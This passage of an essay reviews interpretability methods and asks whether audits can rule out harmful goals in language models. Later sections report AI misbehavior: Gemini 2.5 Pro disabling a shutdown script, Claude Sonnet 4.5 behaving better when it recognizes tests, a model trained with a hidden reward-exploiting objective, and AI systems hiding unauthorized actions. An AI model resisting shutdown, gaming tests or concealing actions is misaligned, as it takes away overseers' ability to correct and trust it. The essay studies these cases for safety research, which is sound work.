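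The researchers at first mislabeled the feature for "6 plus 9" as "the sum ends in 5", because in ordinary text a 5 usually came next. They could correct the label because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, few enough to test them all. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for something like the many subtle variations of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

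Haiku also uses the "6 plus 9" feature outside arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. They have not explained how a citation leads the model to add.

### When the graphs fail

The method worked for addition, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, an experienced person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before any further tests. Anthropic estimated that the analysis takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, 1,000 short prompts would take one researcher about a working year and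 yield perhaps 250 useful graphs, each covering only a fraction of what the model computed.

Some of the failures come from the transcoder. When the best version for an 18-layer research model replaced all the MLPs, with no error nodes, it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which left out easy tokens that the model had predicted with at least 80% confidence. In Haiku, the features missed about 22% of the MLPs' output, by a normalized measure of error. The missing part can be what a researcher wants to see. For example, in a disguised request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

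The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even more specialized features. An explanation of how the model handles one prompt may therefore not apply to another, even if the model does the same thing in both.

Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly shows that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model drew on that word instead of another, which is the more interesting question.

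Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap a few months later. An attention head computes a score for how much one position should draw on another. If features qᵢ are active at the current position and kⱼ at the earlier one, most of the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum of qᵢ × kⱼ × wᵢⱼ

The head's weights and the features' directions determine wᵢⱼ, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. In the example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in these heads, the model predicted typical aunts' names instead of "Sally". They had to suppress it in 3 to 10% of the heads between the two words, probably because other heads compensate when one stops responding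 to it.

With 100 active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for every head. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other positions, which matters because positions compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the links through MLPs may again hold only for the text they studied.

### Tracing without a transcoder

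Anthropic released its tracing tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and several groups have since repeated and extended the work. One improvement is to trace neurons directly.

Arora and colleagues tried this on a task that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Haiku, in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Haiku, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, where small sets of neurons handled steps such as getting from a city to its state, and altering those neurons changed the answer.

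Their method estimates every neuron's influence with one backward pass through the model, where the usual method needed ten. But the estimates also hold attention patterns fixed, so using neurons doesn't solve that part of the problem.

Automation could reduce the hours people spend reading attribution graphs. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates this reading, though the evidence so far comes from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and the method doesn't yet cover attention. Faster reading alone has limited benefits, because an agent reading a graph has to deal with the same error nodes and missing attention patterns as a person.

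### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. On average, the circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

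One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

- In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
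- A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one a single mark.

Removing these few nodes from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake nobody had noticed is much better evidence of understanding than giving a feature a sensible label.

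Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. The team doubts that sparse models will ever match the most capable models, and could not scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The team has preliminary results from training a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary one, which would make the approach more widely useful.

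*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Taking the weights apart

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues use on ordinary models writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

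Each piece takes the dot product of its input with **v** and outputs **u** multiplied by the result. If **v** = (1, 0) and **u** = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). Each piece responds to one direction in the activations and adds to another. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

There are endless ways to divide a table like this, so the method's other requirements mostly determine which division it chooses, especially the requirement that any combination of unneeded pieces can be removed safely. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less splitting. They also covered attention, where, for example, two pieces work together to detect "it" with a linking verb such as "is".

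In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply a related method to Qwen3-8B, which is more than 100 times as large as Bushnaq and colleagues' model. They narrow down the possible divisions by tying each piece to activation features that it responds to or produces. This makes the method practical for larger models, but also means the pieces can only be as good as the features.

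### Explanations that a programmer could run

Some researchers complain that, although the literature describes many circuits, very few natural behaviors have an explanation that could be written as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The features in a graph are often suggestive, but the arrows between them may add little. Researchers also return to the same few examples. In a classic one, indirect object identification, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Cao and colleagues used it again in 2026 to check their method.

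The addition example comes fairly close to meeting this standard:

```
last  = table[last digit of a][last digit of b]
rough = estimate(a, b)
return the number closest to rough that ends in last
```

But the outline leaves out most of the difficulty because it doesn't define "estimate". The graph contains several estimates of different precision, and a full program would have to specify how wide each one is and how the model combines them. It would also have to output 91 when someone reverses the "ends in 9" features, whereas this outline suggests 92. The circuit for quotation marks has no such gaps, but it belongs to a small model built to be readable.

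Pseudocode may be the wrong standard. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost every prompt involved several mechanisms in parallel, and concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully. If they are right, a short program would describe most behaviors inaccurately, however good the tools become. The sparse models show that short programs can do some of the same tasks, but not that ordinary models contain those programs.

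### Several circuits for one behavior

Different circuits may also reproduce the same behavior equally well. Méloux and colleagues found this when they searched a tiny XOR network for working circuits, and again when they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that carried it out. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

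To test a candidate algorithm, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly represent an intermediate step from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The swap from Texas to California was a test of this kind. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on their network, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one place. A successful swap may therefore be consistent with more than one explanation.

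Philosophers of science often accept more than one explanation of the same thing, because explanations can serve different purposes or leave out different details. This doesn't fully answer the problem, since Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the type of simplification fixed. As possible responses, they discuss accepting any explanation that predicts and controls behavior, setting stricter criteria, and combining several kinds of test.

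The newer methods can be seen as attempts to set stricter criteria. Gao and colleagues require a circuit to be necessary, Bushnaq and colleagues test the worst combination of removals, and Cao and colleagues use the activations to rule out some ways of dividing the weights. Each method should leave fewer competing explanations, though none guarantees that only one will remain.

Sometimes two explanations may both be right. Haiku has the two-step path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Someone who found only one of these would have a true but incomplete account. An incomplete account is less worrying than two accounts that contradict each other, and more tracing can fix it.

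### What the analogies predicted

On a hopeful reading of the decompiling analogy, most of the work would be over once the features had names. But with 30 million features for Haiku, researchers still could not satisfactorily explain what the model did on about three prompts in four. The expectation was much closer to right in sparse models, where nine connections were enough to state a complete procedure. These results are consistent with Olah's argument, since he claimed only that the names were necessary.

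The comparison with neuroscience suggested that a catalogue of responses would leave the mechanisms unexplained, and the mistaken label for "6 plus 9" is a clear example. The comparison is a less reliable guide to the speed of progress, because a researcher who can run all 10,000 sums and reverse any feature can answer questions in hours that would be very hard to answer in an animal. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also compare the study of models to biology, because nobody designed the mechanisms in either. That comparison suggests steady progress on particular mechanisms rather than a sudden understanding of the whole model, which is how the work has gone so far.

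The comparison with language depends largely on whether a model's rules are general, like those of a grammar. At least some are, since the "6 plus 9" feature does the same job in sums, tables and citations. But there was no common feature behind twelve uses of "during". Either the model has many narrow rules for choosing that word, or it has one general rule that the transcoder split into pieces. How much work remains depends heavily on which is true.

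## How much understanding is needed to check what a system wants

The three analogies imply different amounts of remaining work, partly because they assume different goals. Someone who compares a model to a compiled program may want to read all of it, while someone with a word list may only want the gist of a letter. In AI safety, the goal is often to learn what a system wants, meaning which outcomes its computation steers toward.

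People checking what a system wants may want to show that a certain mechanism is present, for instance that a model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. One well-tested finding is enough to show this. They may also want to show that a model has no mechanism that steers it toward harm, but any part of the model that nobody has examined could contain one.

A reader with a Kalamang word list can tell that a text mentions fish, but would have to understand every sentence of a Kalamang contract to be sure it contains no promise to pay. Similarly, a neuroscientist can show that a mouse has neurons tuned to vertical bars by recording a few of them, but can rule out very little about the neurons that didn't respond reliably to anything in the Allen Institute's survey.

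The library's late-fee function shows how large the difference can be even in a few lines of code. To confirm that the function has a maximum charge, a reader only has to find the line that compares the fee with 1000. The claim that it never returns a negative charge covers all possible inputs, and it is false. Whole numbers in C usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a book is 50,000 days late at 50,000 cents a day, the product is 2.5 billion, which most processors would turn into about −1.8 billion. That is below the maximum, so the function returns a negative charge of almost 18 million dollars. A reader couldn't learn this from the variable names or find it by trying realistic values.

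### Reading only the part that matters

Reverse engineers mostly make presence claims. Yona told Nanda that they rarely try to decompile a whole program, which would be "a massive waste of time". Program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and analysts try to learn what they need while translating as few instructions as possible. They first run the program on many inputs, guess how it might work, and look for inputs that would distinguish between competing guesses. Beginners tend to trace every variable, while experts start with a guess about the whole program and look closely only at the parts that matter to them.

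One of Yona's examples is finding where a program checks its serial number. When the number is wrong, the program calls the operating system to display an error message. The analyst sets the program to pause wherever it makes such a call, enters a wrong number, and sees where it stops. The list of functions running at that moment leads back to the check. The analyst needs to read only a handful of functions and can ignore the rest of the file.

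Nanda had imagined that reverse engineers aim to recover all the source code, and was surprised by how much their work depends on choosing what to leave out. The successes behind the decompiling analogy show that people can find a particular mechanism in a huge program without understanding most of it. They are much weaker evidence that people can understand a huge program completely, because reverse engineers seldom need to.

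### Proving that a fault is absent

People use formal verification to show that a program lacks a whole class of faults. They state mathematically what the program must do, or must never do, and write a proof that a computer can check. One of the best-known examples is seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that the seL4 proof shows the code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input.

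According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the program took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Each line of code required 23 lines of proof and about half a day of work, assuming 220 working days a year. The verifiers started with the complete source code, including all its names and statements, so in the decompiling analogy, the program was already fully readable.

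AI has since made such proofs, which used to take experts years, far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

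The libraries already had tests for fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program many generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. OpenNET's Russian-language summary, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains that the team automatically turned these tests into specifications. Fuzzing can show only that the tested inputs caused no crash. The proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, which is more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs. A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes.

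The comparison with seL4 is not quite fair, because showing that a library doesn't crash is easier than showing that it does everything it should. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to be well suited to writing proofs because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. The proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Interpretability has no comparable checker, so when a language model describes another model's activations in English, no program can confirm that the description is right.

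### What a proof is about

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people needed, so somebody has to write a specification. For the library's function, the specification could require the charge to be between 0 and 1,000 cents whenever the book is 0 to 36,500 days late and the rate is 0 to 1,000 cents a day. The product of the days late and the rate is at most 36.5 million, too small to cause the earlier fault, and a short proof can go through the cases. Within the grace period, the charge is 0. After that, it is the product if the product is at most 1,000, and 1,000 otherwise.

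But a function that always returned 0 would meet the same specification, and the library would never collect any money. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, think that specifications have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. In one example they give, researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. When the tool translated this into formal language, it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem. In another study they cite, the software accepted 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5% of them matched the original meaning.

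A proof may also be about the wrong object. If an AI rewrites a program in a formal language and proves something about the rewrite, the result doesn't automatically hold for the original program. Anthropic avoided this problem by working on the compiled code. A proof about a neural network could likewise use its actual weights, but a proof about a transcoder would apply only to an approximate rewrite of the model.

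No one has written a specification for "wants nothing harmful." A programmer can specify that a program never reads outside its own memory, because the processor and the program determine what counts as outside. There is no comparable way to determine which of a language model's outputs count as harmful. A command that deletes files may be maintenance or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and what the files contain. Harmful wants are even harder to specify, since a model could have them for years without acting on them.

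One could write the specification in terms of features and require, for instance, that a feature labeled "deceiving the user" never affects an answer. A valid proof of this might be as useless as the theorem about 3ˣ, because the feature might respond only to stories about deception while the model deceives people by some other means. Narrow tasks are more promising. For the circuit that closes strings in Python code, the specification is that the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. But nobody needs an absence claim about quotation marks, and even if AI makes proofs easy to write, people still have to work out what to prove about a model's goals.

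### Finding an objective that somebody hid

Auditors have done better with claims that a goal is present. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point to an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal through further training and asked other researchers to find it. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The resulting model tended to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for.

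Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data, and attempts to provoke unusual behavior. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its activations or training data.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues admire the experiment but call it far from perfect. The teams received training data that included the suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search for texts on a suspicious topic. It is unclear whether such a search would work on a model that had acquired an objective by accident, without any documents describing it.

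A later experiment partly answers this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed even without the training data. So such descriptions, though many of their details are false, can help an auditor find an objective that no available document reveals.

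However, researchers had planted the objective in both experiments. Auditors also need to know how often the same methods would lead them to report an objective in a model that has none. The three successful teams showed that the model had the planted objective, but they did not rule out others.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds nothing still provides some evidence. Suppose that before the audit, the chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism is p. Suppose also that the audit would detect the mechanism in a share c of the places where it could be. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

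p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 10%, the results are:

| Share covered (c) | Chance of a harmful mechanism after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit that covers half the model leaves more than half the original risk, and coverage has to be nearly complete before the risk becomes very small. In software, a proof can provide complete coverage for one kind of fault. Nobody knows how much coverage an audit of a language model achieves. Attribution graphs gave researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but that doesn't mean the graphs covered a quarter of the model's mechanisms.

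The calculation is also too optimistic if harmful mechanisms tend to be in parts of a model where the tools work badly, as they did on Haiku's refusal to help with password-stealing software. If developers train a model to look harmless to their tools, they may also favor versions whose harmful computation the tools can't read. In that case, the relevant c would be lower than the model's average.

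### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering because progress had been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and had learned little about whether the resulting dictionaries were useful. It now works on proxy tasks, which are problems with measurable results that stand in for a larger goal in AI safety. On these tasks, dictionaries were good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods were usually better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers already had in mind.

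Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

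The researchers needed very little understanding of Sonnet to do this. A direction from one pair of prompts was enough, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The finding that the tests had been missing misbehavior is a presence claim. It could have been false if removing the direction also removed something else, and that caused the misbehavior. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this happened but say researchers have to check for it. The result doesn't establish that 8% is the true rate or that the model has no other problems.

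Another of their investigations did not look inside the model. While solving math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers added that shutdown came first, it always complied. They could explain this worrying behavior only because the model wrote out its reasoning.

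In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described completely reverse engineering a model to be sure that it contains no deception as a narrow aim. Nanda had already said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that people are unlikely ever to understand enough to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". The team describes complete reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't regard it as useless.

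Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with disappointment. Claude models and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations like the one on Gemini may therefore become less reliable.

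Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Using them in a supporting role is sensible, because this kind of method can show that something is present in a model but is less able to show that it is absent. Investigators can check an alarm by other means, but the absence of an alarm is, on its own, weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

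### The case for continuing

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models at OpenAI, published a defense of full understanding, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the simpler methods to debugging a program by having it print a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A proper debugger, which lets a programmer stop the program and inspect everything, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects this advantage to matter most when a model's outward behavior fits more than one explanation, as when the model is scheming.

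Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Gao cites progress on circuits in reply to the objection that ambitious work lacks measurable results. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes the sentence about Mary and John. In the sparse models, about half a dozen neurons and parts of attention heads can explain behavior of similar complexity, although researchers trained those models to be readable. Gao admits that all current methods score exactly zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers must use weaker ones.

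A reader replied to Gao that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would make it wrong. This is the absence problem again, and Gao's essay doesn't solve it. Understanding can still be useful without a guarantee, because it lets an audit cover more of the model. But the reader asked why anyone who settles for that should call the work ambitious.

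Another reader gave what may be a better argument for continuing. Developers are tempted to train a model against any tool that detects bad behavior, which teaches the model to avoid detection. Someone who understands the cause of the behavior could correct it directly, instead of training until the tool no longer detects it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that when a tool describes an activation in text, nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description.

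The two sides agree more about what to do than these arguments suggest, since DeepMind's team wants some people to keep trying and Gao values exploratory work. Their larger disagreement is over how much of a model it is safe to leave unexplained. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think networks have some readable structure, which contains the main factors behind their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on what it can do.

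Checking what a system wants with only partial understanding would be reasonable if any dangerous objective had to be in the part of the model we can read. A goal that guides a model through a long plan has to influence many decisions, so an auditor should have many chances to notice it. An auditor may not have as many chances to notice a rule that acts once, on a rare input, like the multiplication that makes the library owe a borrower 18 million dollars.
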